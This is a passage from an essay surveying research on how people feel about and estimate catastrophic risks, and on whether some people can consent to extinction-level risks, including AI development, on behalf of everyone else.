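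But in a sample of 25, those two or three people account for between £8,000 and £12,000 of the £13,175 average, because they gave the maximum even for a single life. The cap also kept them from giving more for larger groups. Assuming they gave the maximum for the largest group too, everyone else's spending rose about 13-fold if there were two of them and about 55-fold if there were three. Both figures are still a tiny fraction of ten thousand, so the conclusion holds, but the exact ratio is unreliable. Most participants were also young and left-leaning, and people with a background in economics or mathematics could not take part. An overseer who reads casualty estimates for a living might do better, or she might be more numb.

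### Can't feel or won't feel

One of the two main explanations for why feeling might not keep up with the number of victims is that people have a limited capacity for attention. They attend closely to a single person and form a coherent impression of her, but they cannot do this for a crowd. Västfjäll's family of eight fits this explanation, since grouping the children made them easier to perceive as a unit.

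The other explanation, which is closer to what Lifton heard in Hiroshima, is that people have a motive to feel less. They may expect that caring about a crowd will hurt or cost them money, and so suppress the feeling before it starts. Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne tested this in 2011. They had 120 people read about either one child or eight children in Darfur, and told half of them that they would later be asked how much they would donate. Those who expected the request felt more compassion for one child than for eight, while those who did not expect it felt more for the eight. Cameron and Payne inferred that people can feel for groups but stop themselves when doing so might cost them money. Cameron later drew the hopeful conclusion that "people can choose to feel more compassion for mass suffering".

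*Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited* (Hagman, Tinghög and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with 1,177 Americans and did not get the same result. People felt more compassion for eight children than for one, whether or not they had been warned of a request. The warning was a poor way to vary expectations, because more than half of those who had not been warned expected a request anyway, presumably because pictures of suffering children usually come with one. The researchers therefore regrouped the participants by what they said they had expected. Those who had expected a request reported more compassion than those who had not.

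Slovic and Västfjäll, who favour the limited-capacity explanation, were among Hagman's co-authors, but the result does little to support their view either. If eight children arouse more compassion than one, there is no collapse in compassion to explain. Västfjäll's electrode measurements had seemed to support a limit, because giving fell along with activity in the smiling muscle but was unrelated to activity in the frowning muscle. If people were avoiding distress, one would expect giving to be related to frowning. But students who are about to give money may also smile at the thought of their own generosity, so activity in the smiling muscle is an uncertain guide to what they felt for the children.

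The dispute matters for consent because an overseer can work around a motive to feel less. If people suppress their feelings when caring would demand a lot of them, the minister who must pay for flood defences is poorly placed to judge how terrible a flood would be, and the government could ask someone else. A fixed limit on feeling would affect anyone it asked. Present evidence doesn't settle the dispute, and both explanations could be partly right.

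### Is extinction worse than near-extinction?

All these experiments concern numbers of victims, but extinction would also mean the loss of everyone who might have lived later. Derek Parfit predicted that most people would overlook this loss. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) presented 1,251 British and 855 American participants with a version of his comparison between three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everybody. Participants who ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second or between the second and third. The study counted those who chose the latter as finding extinction uniquely bad.

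Different groups read different versions of the question:

| Version | British who found extinction uniquely bad | Americans who found extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|---|
| People die, with no further comment | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| The catastrophe sterilizes people instead of killing them | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
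| Survivors eventually build a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% |

Parfit was right about most people, but their answer to the plain version isn't a sign of numbness. The first difference is 80% of humanity and the second is 20%, so anyone who only counts the dead will call the first four times as great. Most participants responded correctly to the number of victims but left out a consideration other than that number.

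The zebra results seem to count against Anders's view that people fail to understand extinction because they feel too little. Schubert and his colleagues chose the zebra and sterilization cases so that people would feel less for the immediate victims, and more people then noticed what was special about losing the whole species, although the American increase with sterilization was small enough to be due to chance. Strong feeling for the dying seems to have drawn attention away from the lost future. The reminder also worked, and it was a few sentences of plain description that helped people conceive of the loss without helping them picture it.

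The reminder also directed participants' thinking, and the last version assumed a happy future, which nobody can check. In a blog post about the results, Schubert suggested that people's views on how bad extinction would be "may be relatively unstable", partly because most of them have not thought much about the question. By contrast, 24 out of 28 people whose main cause was preventing such catastrophes found extinction uniquely bad without any prompting. An official who polled the public about a risk of extinction could roughly double the share who find extinction uniquely bad by adding a paragraph, and it would be hard to say which poll recorded what the public had accepted.

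### Rules and arithmetic

Slovic concluded in 2007 that since people cannot rely on moral feeling to move them against genocide, the burden falls "squarely upon the shoulders of moral argument and international law". Applied more widely, the advice is to leave small emergencies to feeling and to decide large ones by calculation and by rules agreed on beforehand.

Such rules, like the laws Scarry favours, do not depend on how anyone feels at the time, but somebody still has to apply them. The Genocide Convention of 1948 obliged states to prevent genocide. In September 2004 Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, told a Senate committee that genocide had taken place in Darfur, but that this finding required no new action from the United States.

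Calculation makes inconsistency easier to see, at least on paper, because it shows when someone has valued the same life at $1,111 in one place and $100 in another. But teaching people to calculate may not change what they want. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, gave several hundred Americans ten to fifteen minutes of training in expected value, with practice questions on risks such as a volcanic eruption, and told them to apply it. Most learned the method, but the trained group gave preventing extinction no higher priority relative to health care or education than untrained people did. The training did lower their median estimate of the probability of extinction this century, to 5%, compared with 12% in the untrained group.

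In another of these studies, some people first said how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority. Their median answer to the same question about extinction was 9.5%, compared with 20% among people who had not thought about the city. Their priorities did not change either. Coleman and his colleagues suggest that such priorities may be fairly fixed. The participants may also have had reasons that the calculation left out, such as a stronger duty to people who are suffering now.

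A deeper objection is that someone has to choose the values used in the calculation. Västfjäll and his colleagues hold that without affect, the quick feeling that something is good or bad, information "lacks meaning" and plays no part in decisions. If they are right, an overseer who distrusts her feelings about a million deaths and uses a formula instead will still have to consult her feelings to decide what one death is worth.

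She could answer that feeling works well enough for one person, and that she can use arithmetic for larger numbers. Moche and her colleagues tested a method of this kind, invented by Christopher Hsee and others. They asked people how much they would give towards a Christmas present for one poor child, and then how much they would give for all 20 children at a kindergarten. The average offer for the 20 was about $90, compared with $47 from people who were asked only about the 20. So people can apply the value they place on one child to many, if they are asked about the one child first.

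But the value they carry over can shift easily. Small's participants gave Rokia less than half as much after reading a few sentences about their own inconsistency, and they became consistent by caring less about her rather than more about the millions. Small and her colleagues accept that no amount is the "correct" value of a life. An overseer who multiplies carefully will apply the same standard to a village and a continent, but she cannot tell from the multiplication whether that standard is too low.

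## How do images and feelings change judgements of probability?

An overseer who multiplies the value of a loss by its probability needs sound estimates of both. Whether she gets the probability from an expert or judges it herself, what she pictures and how she feels can change how likely she thinks a disaster is, or whether she considers its likelihood at all.

### Judging a risk by whether one likes it

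People usually judge riskier things to be less beneficial. They rate vaccines and X-rays as very beneficial and not very risky, and food additives as risky and not very beneficial. But governments tend to ban things that are both dangerous and useless, so among the things still allowed, greater risk should if anything go with greater benefit.

Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, attributed this to a mental shortcut. On their account, people use a quick overall feeling about nuclear power, good or bad, to judge both its risks and its benefits. Those who like nuclear power therefore judge it both safer and more useful.

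If feeling is quicker than analysis, people in a hurry should rely on it more. Finucane and her colleagues asked 54 students in Western Australia to rate the risks and benefits of 23 things, from bicycles to pesticides. About half had 5.2 seconds for each rating, and the rest had no time limit. For each item, the researchers calculated the correlation between the two ratings, which is −1 if they are perfectly opposed and 0 if they are unrelated. It averaged −0.37 among the hurried students and −0.12 among the others. For alcohol, the correlations were −0.71 and 0.07. When the researchers instead compared ratings within each student, the effect of hurrying was only borderline.

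In a second experiment, 213 students in Oregon read short passages about either the risks or the benefits of a technology. After students read that nuclear power had a good safety record, their average rating of its risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. Their average rating of its benefits rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the passage did not mention any benefits. However, only half the ratings of the quality a passage described, risk or benefit, moved in the intended direction. In those cases, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time and the opposite way 23% of the time.

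In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022) repeated the second experiment with 1,552 British and American participants. They found the same pattern, except that reading about low benefits did not make a technology seem riskier. They point out that the experiment did not show that feelings connect the ratings of risk and benefit. A participant might instead reason that an industry that runs its plants safely is probably also good at producing electricity.

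Whatever the explanation, this pattern is a problem for consent, because overseers usually hear about a risk from people who also want to describe the benefits. After listening to an hour on the advantages of a new reactor, an official may think it is safer without having learned anything about its safety.

### Fear that ignores the calculation

Finucane's students used feeling to reach a judgement. In *Risk as Feelings*, Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001) argued that feeling can also conflict with judgement, and that when it does, it often determines what people do. A traveller may know that flying is safer than driving and still be frightened only on the plane. A careful calculation of whether to fly can include emotions she expects to have later, such as regret, but the fear she has while deciding depends on things the calculation would leave out, such as how vividly she can picture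 a crash and how soon the plane leaves.

In their own experiment, they asked 115 students to imagine discovering that their taxi driver was drunk. The students could stay in the taxi or walk five miles. On a scale from 0 to 5, the students rated their own worry at 3.71 and the average student's at 3.16. They also rated themselves more likely to get out (2.93 versus 2.39). Students who reported a larger gap between their own worry and the average student's also reported a larger gap in willingness to walk. This fits the theory but is weak evidence for it, because students who simply think they are more sensible than their classmates would give the same answers.

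Studies of patients with brain damage provide better evidence. Antoine Bechara, Antonio Damasio and their colleagues had people draw cards from four decks. Two decks paid $100 a card but occasionally imposed losses so large that anyone who kept choosing them would lose money overall. The other two paid $50 a card and were safer. Healthy players began to sweat slightly before drawing from a dangerous deck. Patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex did not, and they returned to the dangerous decks sooner after a loss than healthy players did. Many of these patients went bankrupt, although they understood the game and wanted to win.

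This supports Anders's claim that feeling is what holds people back. But Loewenstein and his colleagues note that fear helped only because of how the experimenters had arranged the decks. If the risky decks had been the better bet, the patients would have won more than everyone else. Outside the laboratory, fear of losses has led many employees to keep their retirement savings in safe investments that earned far less than shares.

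Mental images seem to produce much of this fear. In an experiment by Baba Shiv and Joel Huber, people who attended to their feelings gave more weight to a frightening drawback in a product, such as a computer's lack of protection against power surges. The effect disappeared when the experimenters told them not to picture using the product. In *A causal link between mental imagery and affect-laden perception of climate change*, Karlsson, Asutay and Västfjäll (2023) systematically varied how much people used mental imagery when thinking about climate risks, and they report that imagery had a causal effect on feelings and perceived risk.

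A rating of perceived risk combines how bad an outcome would be with how likely it is. Someone who pictures her street under water and then rates flooding as riskier may understand better what a flood does, or she may think a flood is more likely despite having no new evidence. The image could also have both effects, so she could understand the outcome better and still misjudge its probability.

### From a 1% chance to a 99% chance

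A mental picture of a disaster does not include its probability. People imagine winning the lottery in the same way whether the odds are one in ten thousand or one in ten million. Loewenstein and his colleagues describe older experiments in which volunteers waited for an electric shock while researchers measured their heart rate and sweating. The volunteers' bodies reacted more when they expected a stronger shock, but the probability of the shock made no difference unless it was zero.

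Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, argued that probability therefore affects choices less when the outcome arouses strong feeling. In one of their experiments, which Loewenstein and his colleagues report, people said how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20 or of receiving a brief, painful shock:

| Outcome to avoid | Payment at a 1% chance | Payment at a 99% chance |
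|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| An electric shock | $7 | $10 |

The probability rose 99-fold, from 1% to 99% in the last column, while payments rose 18-fold for the money and by less than half for the shock. If avoiding an almost certain shock is worth $10, avoiding a 1% chance of one should be worth about ten cents, but people offered 70 times as much.

Rottenstreich and Hsee found something similar for pleasant outcomes. They asked 40 people to choose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. When the prize was certain, 35% chose the kiss, but when there was a 1% chance of getting it, 70% did. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in its atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat this choice and marks it as failed. Of the 7,218 participants, 51% chose the kiss when it was certain and 47% when it was unlikely, a small difference in the opposite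 direction to the original result.

The evidence for this effect is stronger for frightening outcomes than for kisses, because the failed replication did not test the shock and later experiments on fear agree with the original. In one, people demanded as much money to accept a 1% chance of a painful shock as to accept a certain one. In another, people read a vivid account of cancer caused by arsenic in drinking water, and a tenfold difference in the risk did not change how much they would pay to remove it.

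Even calm people have trouble with small probabilities. Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, describes a study by Howard Kunreuther and colleagues in which people offered to pay the same insurance premium, on average, for risks of one in 100,000, one in a million and one in ten million. Each person saw only one figure, and few people know what to make of such a number on its own. But seeing two figures together may not help much. In another study, people would pay only 20% more to cut a risk of serious injury by 12 in 100,000 than to cut it by 4 in 100,000, although the first cut is three times as large. People also tend to sort risks into safe and unsafe. Below some threshold they pay almost nothing for insurance, and above it they pay far more than the expected loss.

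As Sunstein says, it may be sensible for one person to treat a risk of one in 500,000 as zero. But an official who imposes that risk on 200 million people should expect it to harm 400 of them. Two of the figures quoted for Trinity, three in a million and three in ten million, both sound like "practically never". With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, the first means about 6,900 expected deaths and the second about 690.

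An overseer who would give the same answer at any probability has judged only the outcome. Her refusal may be too cautious, and her agreement is hard to call consent to that particular risk, because she has permitted it without judging its size.

Pictures can help people judge a probability if they show the probability instead of the disaster. Phaedra Corso and her colleagues (2001) gave some people a page of dots, with some dots marked to show the chance of dying. These people offered to pay roughly in proportion to how much the risk would be reduced.

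### Imagining an event can make it seem likelier or less likely

In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the upcoming 1976 American presidential election. Students who imagined a Carter victory thought Carter was more likely to win than students who imagined a Ford victory did. Another 93 students imagined a good or bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but they did not predict a better win-loss record. Asking students to also explain the imagined result made no further difference. Carroll concluded that people judge an event more likely when it comes to mind more easily, a shortcut psychologists call the availability heuristic.

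People may overestimate an outcome's probability even when nobody asks them to imagine it. In *Inflation of Conditional Predictions*, Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork gave 30 Israeli students pairs of words and asked what percentage of people would reply to the first word with the second. The students' estimates averaged 49.6%, but the true figure was 9.4%. Koriat and his colleagues think that naming an outcome draws attention to whatever makes it plausible, so several rival outcomes can each seem likely, even when people's estimates of their probabilities add up to more than 100%. If overseers react to hazards in the same way, they will overestimate the probability of each hazard on a list and assign none to hazards nobody has thought of.

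Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and two colleagues (1985) tested what happens when an event is hard to imagine. They told 120 students at Arizona State University about an invented disease, Hyposcenia-B, that was supposedly spreading on campus. Some read that it caused tiredness, muscle aches and severe headaches, which they could easily picture. Others read that it caused a vague sense of disorientation, a malfunctioning nervous system and an inflamed liver, which were harder to picture. Students who imagined having the easy symptoms thought they were more likely to catch the disease. Those who tried to imagine the hard ones thought they were less likely to catch it, apparently because they took their difficulty as a sign that it would not happen.

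The second result counts against Anders's expectation that people would become more wary each time they failed to picture nuclear destruction. Failing seems to have reassured Sherman's students. An official who tries and fails to picture the air burning might likewise conclude that it is a physicist's fantasy. Asking overseers to imagine something unprecedented could therefore make them less worried about it than a plain description would.

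Psychologists have tested this second effect much less than the first, and a single experiment on an invented illness is weak evidence. Petrova and Cialdini (2005) found a similar effect in advertising, where asking people to imagine a holiday could make it less appealing if they found it hard to picture. But that experiment measured how much people wanted a holiday, not how likely they thought one was, and Cialdini had also worked on the illness experiment.

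Better-tested research on recall supports the general idea that people sometimes treat difficulty as evidence. Norbert Schwarz and his colleagues (1991) found that people who had to recall twelve occasions when they had been assertive rated themselves less assertive than people who recalled six, presumably because recalling twelve was hard. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2018) pooled 263 studies of this kind and found a medium-sized effect on average. The feeling of ease or difficulty explained between a third and a half of that effect. How far this applies to catastrophes is uncertain.

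Repeatedly imagining an event may have the opposite effect and make it seem more likely. Szpunar and Schacter (2013) had people imagine future encounters with others, some once and some several times. Repetition made pleasant and unpleasant encounters seem more plausible but had no effect on neutral ones. These were everyday encounters that anyone can imagine, but if catastrophes work the same way, an overseer's estimate may change without her learning anything about the probability. She may think a disaster less likely if she fails to imagine it on her first attempt, and more likely if she succeeds and then rehearses it for a month. It would be safer for her to estimate the probability from the evidence first, and to imagine the outcome only when judging how bad it would be.

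### Why a better story is less probable

Someone who wants to help an overseer imagine a catastrophe will probably tell her a story, and a good story needs details. Each detail makes the story easier to picture but also adds something that could turn out to be wrong.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983) showed that even professional forecasters can easily overlook that two events together cannot be more likely than either one alone. At a congress in Istanbul in July 1982, they asked one group of forecasters for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

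The second figure can't be higher than the first if both are right, because every future that contains the invasion and the suspension also contains the suspension. Suppose the chance of an invasion is 2%, and the chance of a suspension is 10% if there is an invasion and 0.1% if there is none. The longer story then has a probability of

0.02 × 0.10 = 0.0020, or 0.2%

A suspension could also happen without an invasion, so its total probability is

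0.02 × 0.10 + 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.00298, or about 0.3%

The conjunction error is judging a combination of events to be more likely than one of its parts. The invasion probably misled the forecasters by supplying a reason to suspend relations, when few of them could think of one offhand. Travellers made a similar mistake in a study that Loewenstein and his colleagues describe. They were willing to pay more for flight insurance against death from "terrorist acts" than against death from "all possible causes", which include terrorism.

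People make the error less often when they count cases. Tversky and Kahneman asked some people what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65% gave a higher figure for the second group. When others estimated how many of 100 men belonged to each group, only 25% did. An overseer could do the same by imagining a thousand possible versions of next year and estimating in how many the whole story comes true.

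Details add up quickly. A scenario with ten steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, has a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, although no single step looks doubtful. But an overseer who notices this can make the reverse mistake. If a catastrophe could happen in fifty ways, showing that one detailed story is improbable says little about the other forty-nine. She needs the story to understand what might happen and the total over all the ways it could happen to judge the risk. (AI-made images present the same problem, since an image has to show one particular disaster.)

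### Dividing money among several catastrophes

Overseers usually face more than one danger. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, studied how people divide a budget among several catastrophes, any one of which would end humanity. Avoiding one is useless if another happens, so the chance of avoiding them all is what matters. If the risks are independent, that chance is the product of the chances of avoiding each one.

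This has an odd consequence. Suppose humanity has a 20% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 60% chance of surviving another. Spending the whole budget on either catastrophe would raise the chance of surviving that one by 20 percentage points, and spending half would raise it by 10.

| Spending | Survive the first | Survive the second | Survive both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 60% | 12% |
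| Everything on the second | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| Half on each | 30% | 70% | 21% |
| Everything on the first | 40% | 60% | 24% |

The money adds 20 percentage points to either chance of survival, but it doubles the chance of surviving the first catastrophe and raises the chance of surviving the second by only a third. A smaller gain in points can even be more valuable. Elga and his colleagues give an example in which the two chances of survival are 4% and 40%. Raising the 4% to 9% makes the chance of surviving both catastrophes 3.6%, while raising the 40% to 80% makes it only 3.2%.

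Their general rule is to divide the chance of surviving each risk by the number of percentage points the whole budget would add to that chance. Money should go first to the risk with the lowest ratio. Spending raises that ratio, and if it reaches the next lowest, the two risks should share the remaining money. In the table, the first catastrophe's ratio starts at 20/20 = 1 and the second's at 60/20 = 3. Spending the whole budget on the first raises its ratio only to 2, so the second gets nothing.

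Elga and his colleagues asked Americans to imagine running an organization that reduces such risks and to divide $100 million among three of them. Across the experiments, 2,072 people finished and passed an attention check. Most noticed which risks money could reduce effectively, but they spread the budget too evenly and gave too little to the risks humanity was least likely to survive. When the researchers fitted a simple formula to the choices in the first experiment, they found that people gave the effect of the money about 80% of the weight they should have, and the chance of survival only about 27%.

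The wording may have misled the first group of 783, who read how much money would reduce the chance of each disaster. The other 1,289 read how much it would raise the chance of avoiding each one, and some of them also saw the factor by which it would multiply that chance. Neither change improved their choices. The factor seems to have confused people, because 59% of those who saw it failed the attention check, compared with about a third of the others.

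The error matters much only when some catastrophe is quite likely. If the chances of survival are 99% and 90%, raising the first by one point makes the chance of surviving both 90%, while raising the second by one point makes it 90.09%, so an overseer who chooses wrongly loses very little. The experiments used chances from 1% to 99%. They also tested ordinary members of the public and assumed that each extra dollar helps as much as the last, which Elga and his colleagues admit is usually unrealistic.

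The participants saw bare numbers and misjudged how they combine, so vivid images did not cause the mistake, and better images would not obviously correct it. Elga and his colleagues suggest that a concrete setting might still change how people approach the problem. But an overseer who could imagine all three catastrophes perfectly would still have to multiply, and if one of them frightened her more than the others, she might spend money on preventing it that would do more good elsewhere. Elga and his colleagues would rather show her several complete budgets, each labelled with its effect on the total risk, so that she only has to choose the one that reduces it most.

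## Can some people accept a catastrophic risk for everyone?

An overseer who judged every probability correctly would still have to explain why the decision was hers to make. Like the ranchers near the Trinity nuclear test, most of the people who would die in a worldwide catastrophe would have had no part in accepting the risk. Medical ethics is little help here, because a patient who consents to surgery accepts a risk only to her own body.

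### A veto for everyone

Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, points out that if nobody were allowed to expose others to a risk without their consent, you could stop other people from driving in your town. They could stop you from heating your house with coal, because the smoke slightly raises their risk of disease. Everyone could block everyone else, creating "a society of stalemates". In a large population, this would happen even if very few people refused. If a project affects a million people, and each independently has a one-in-100,000 chance of refusing, the chance that they all agree is 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 22,000.

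If everyone can veto a risk, no large project can go ahead. Without a veto, people who refuse bear the risk anyway, and Hansson denies that this is informed consent. In a passage that Häggström quotes, Hansson objects that such an arrangement "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Informed consent therefore cannot be what permits a large project.

One compromise is to give people a say in proportion to what they stand to lose. A family whose house would vanish under a new reservoir might get a veto, and a family that would lose only its view might get a small say. This could work for a reservoir, but it doesn't help with extinction. Everyone would die, so either everyone gets a veto or nobody does.

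Refusal also affects people who did not choose it. Critics ask who gave AI companies the right to release their models. In *Should GPT exist?*, Aaronson (2023), a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, responds by asking who gave anyone the right to release the printing press or electric power. He adds that campaigners against nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s were sure they were saving the world, but in his view they made it burn more coal and oil and helped cause the climate crisis. He is right that a veto can do harm. But the printing press could not have killed everyone, and a society that rejects a technology can usually adopt it later, though some people may die for lack of it in the meantime.

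Häggström's taxi driver can ask everyone in the car before he tries to jump the canal. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, could not have asked eight billion people about a new model, and by Häggström's account he asked very few or none. Häggström accepts that informed consent suits doctors better than engineers, but he still wants the population to consent collectively to what AI companies do, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. He thinks this would be necessary even if nobody died, because success would transform work and the rest of society. When he wrote in August 2025, he did not see either condition being met.

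### Consent to changing the climate

Häggström thinks the closest comparison may be geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate to counter global warming. One proposal is to spray sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. Nobody could opt out of the result, and it would affect people not yet born. The Oxford Principles, guidelines for governing such work, nevertheless recommend that researchers ideally obtain the prior informed consent of those affected.

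*Consenting to Geoengineering* (Wong, 2016) distinguishes this explicit consent from two weaker kinds. Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to under suitable conditions. Implied consent is what others infer from people's behaviour in a similar case. For example, if people keep buying cars, an official might infer that they would accept another technology that kills no more people than cars do. This inference assumes that one scale can measure both risks and that people who accept a danger as shoppers also accept it as citizens. It also lets whoever measures the risks make the decision. An unprecedented catastrophe creates a more basic problem, because people have not accepted anything similar before.

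Wong argues that the kind of consent people demand depends on their view of democracy. Those who think a decision is legitimate only if everyone affected took part in it will want explicit consent, while those who trust elected representatives may settle for hypothetical consent to the institutions those representatives run. Wong therefore thinks that critics who call sulphate spraying undemocratic because nobody could opt out are assuming one view of democracy.

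Citizens cannot opt out of a tax either, so those critics do need to explain why spraying is different. They can point out that it would be harder to reverse. Citizens can vote to repeal a tax, but suddenly stopping the spraying would let the warming it had masked return within years.

### The Faust parameter

Anyone who accepts a risk for other people needs some limit on how large it may be. Hansson reports that most proposals treat a risk of death as negligible at one in 100,000 or one in a million. Aaronson defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, such as what came before the Big Bang and why there is anything at all. He confessed that his own might be as high as 2%, far above the levels Hansson reports.

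Häggström changes the bargain by having Aaronson accept the 2% risk because AI might save humanity from other dangers. But if AI brought a 2% risk of extinction and removed a 10% one, accepting it would make everyone safer, so the bargain would not be Faustian. In a later post, Aaronson explained that his parameter was not an estimate of the actual danger. He separately gave a probability of about 2% that the race to build AI would play a central part in human extinction, and a similar or higher probability that it would play a central part in saving humanity.

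Häggström does not give his own value for the parameter. He calculates that a one-in-a-million risk to eight billion people means 8,000 expected deaths, but he would not forbid the risk on that ground alone, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses can lead to absurd conclusions. A 2% risk means 160 million expected deaths, and 2% is not a tiny probability.

He also warns against applying the limit to each release separately, since 35 independent releases at 2% leave only a 49% chance of survival. To keep the total risk at 2%, each release could carry at most

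1 − 0.98^(1/35) ≈ 0.00058

or about one in 1,700. The releases may not be independent, of course. If they all share the same possible flaw, surviving the early ones is some evidence that the later ones are safe. If each model is more capable than the last, the risk may instead rise. In either case, Aaronson offered his 2% once, for all the answers together, and not again for every new model.

His parameter tells us what he would accept, but not why anyone else should have to accept it too. Imagine five people whose limits are 0, 0.01%, 0.1%, 2% and 10%. The largest risk that they end up running depends on how many of them have to agree:

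| Who has to agree | Largest risk that can go ahead |
|---|---|
| All five | 0 |
| Any four | 0.01% |
| Any three | 0.1% |
| Any one | 10% |

The last row describes a race in which any company or country can go ahead alone, so the boldest one sets the risk for everyone, even if the other four are careful.

### Electing somebody to decide

In *Should AI Require Societal Informed Consent?*, Green (2023) notes that the buyer of a self-driving car signs forms but the pedestrians it might hit do not. He thinks sending a detailed consent form to every American would be hopelessly impractical. He wants elected officials, who are supposed to look after the public's interests, to start a national conversation about AI. If they do not decide, he expects the companies' lawyers to decide instead.

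Under this arrangement, voters don't have to imagine the catastrophe. But if premise 2 is true, their representatives do, and Anders saw no reason to think that leaders imagine destruction better than other people. Representatives do have staff, hearings and time, which help them conceive of a danger in detail. An election is also a crude way to give permission, because a voter may choose a candidate for her tax policy and dislike her other positions.

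People outside a country get no vote on the risks its government accepts. After fallout from the Castle Bravo test reached the Marshall Islanders in 1954, they petitioned the United Nations to stop the tests. The United States, which administered the islands, went on testing there until 1958. People not yet born can't vote either, though a government can appoint somebody to speak for them. Since 2016, Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner, who can advise public bodies but cannot veto their decisions.

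A referendum would at least separate the risk from other issues. A sceptic could object that if no voter can validly consent to the risk, millions of votes don't add up to valid consent. A democrat could reply that voting is a fair way to settle a disagreement, not a way to collect individual permissions. This is a good reply, but a democrat who makes it gives up the claim that the outvoted minority consented.

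In ordinary democracies, each party accepts defeat now because it gets a peaceful turn in office later. Levinson and Pozen (2026), in *Disconsents*, call this losers' consent. They argue that Americans are finding it harder to give as the parties move apart and each defeat looks like a disaster. For an extinction risk, the bargain fails altogether, because the losers never get another turn if the catastrophe happens. Requiring four-fifths of voters to agree would protect more of them, but it would bring the country closer to Hansson's stalemates.

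### War without the population

Elaine Scarry argues in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) that nuclear weapons took away the say people once had over war. Before them, legislators had to debate and declare a war, and then a great many people had to be willing to fight it. In 1917, soldiers in dozens of French divisions refused to attack, and their commanders postponed large offensives. A nuclear launch needs no debate and very few people. Scarry recalls Richard Nixon's remark in 1974 that he could pick up a telephone and 70 million people would be dead in 25 minutes. She calls this monarchy because one person can decide to launch, even in a country that holds elections.

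She probably overstates the soldiers' consent. Armies conscripted many of them and shot some of those who refused. But even frightened conscripts can stop a war if enough of them put down their rifles, and no comparable group can stop a launch ordered by a president.

Defenders of deterrence reply that the weapons exist to prevent war. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981) that they make governments cautious, since no country can expect to gain much by attacking another that can strike back. On this view, an enemy who knew that Congress had to meet before any retaliation might try to destroy Washington first. Defenders can add that voters accept the policy in advance. In July 2016, the British House of Commons voted by 472 to 117 to replace the submarines that carry the country's nuclear missiles.

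This is a serious reply. The members of parliament openly accepted a risk of nuclear war, as a passenger accepts the risk of a dangerous journey. But they could not accept it for people in countries without nuclear weapons, who might starve if smoke from burning cities ruined their harvests. The argument from speed also applies only to retaliation, because a president who is considering a first strike usually has time to ask Congress. Some defenders want to leave that decision to the president anyway, but their reason is that it makes enemies believe the promise to protect allies, not that time is short.

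### What reasonable people would accept

A doctor who gives an unconscious patient a blood transfusion can justify it by saying that the patient would have agreed. Philosophers in the tradition of John Rawls justify institutions in a similar way, by asking what reasonable people would accept if they did not know which place in society they would occupy. This method can easily include foreigners and future people, since nobody has to contact them. The philosopher can also stipulate that the imagined people understand the catastrophe, so premise 2 does not prevent them from consenting. But premise 2 still makes it hard for the philosopher to work out what they would say.

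Hansson objects that reasonable people use different rules for choosing under risk. Rawls thought that people choosing the basic principles of society would guard against the worst outcome. The economist John Harsanyi thought they would maximize the average person's expected welfare. If a project has a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone and is otherwise safe, Rawls's rule forbids it and Harsanyi's permits it when the benefits are large enough. If doing nothing also carries some chance of extinction, the worst outcome is the same either way and Rawls's rule gives no answer. A philosopher can make everyone agree by giving them the same rule, but then their agreement adds nothing because the rule already determines the answer.

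Another difficulty Wong raises is that geoengineering would change the conditions in which people live, so a choice about it depends on what they think a good life is, and reasonable people disagree about that. He also mentions the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's famous doubt that an agreement nobody actually made can bind anyone.

Hypothetical consent seems to belong in cases where people can't be asked, as with the unconscious patient. If she is awake and says no, the doctor can't overrule her by describing what a reasonable patient would say. Likewise, an overseer can't use hypothetical consent to overrule living people who have refused. For future people, it may be the only kind of consent available. Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, thinks that applying even this kind of consent to future people is confused, and that informed consent gives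 no reason to restrict genetic changes that children would inherit. If he is right, informed consent can't justify such changes either, and an overseer would have to weigh future people's interests directly.

### Fair shares of danger

Perhaps a risk can be fair without anyone's consent. Drivers endanger each other, but nearly all of them gain from living in a society with cars. On one version of this idea, everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, and only a fair system of sharing risks that leaves each exposed person better off can override that right.

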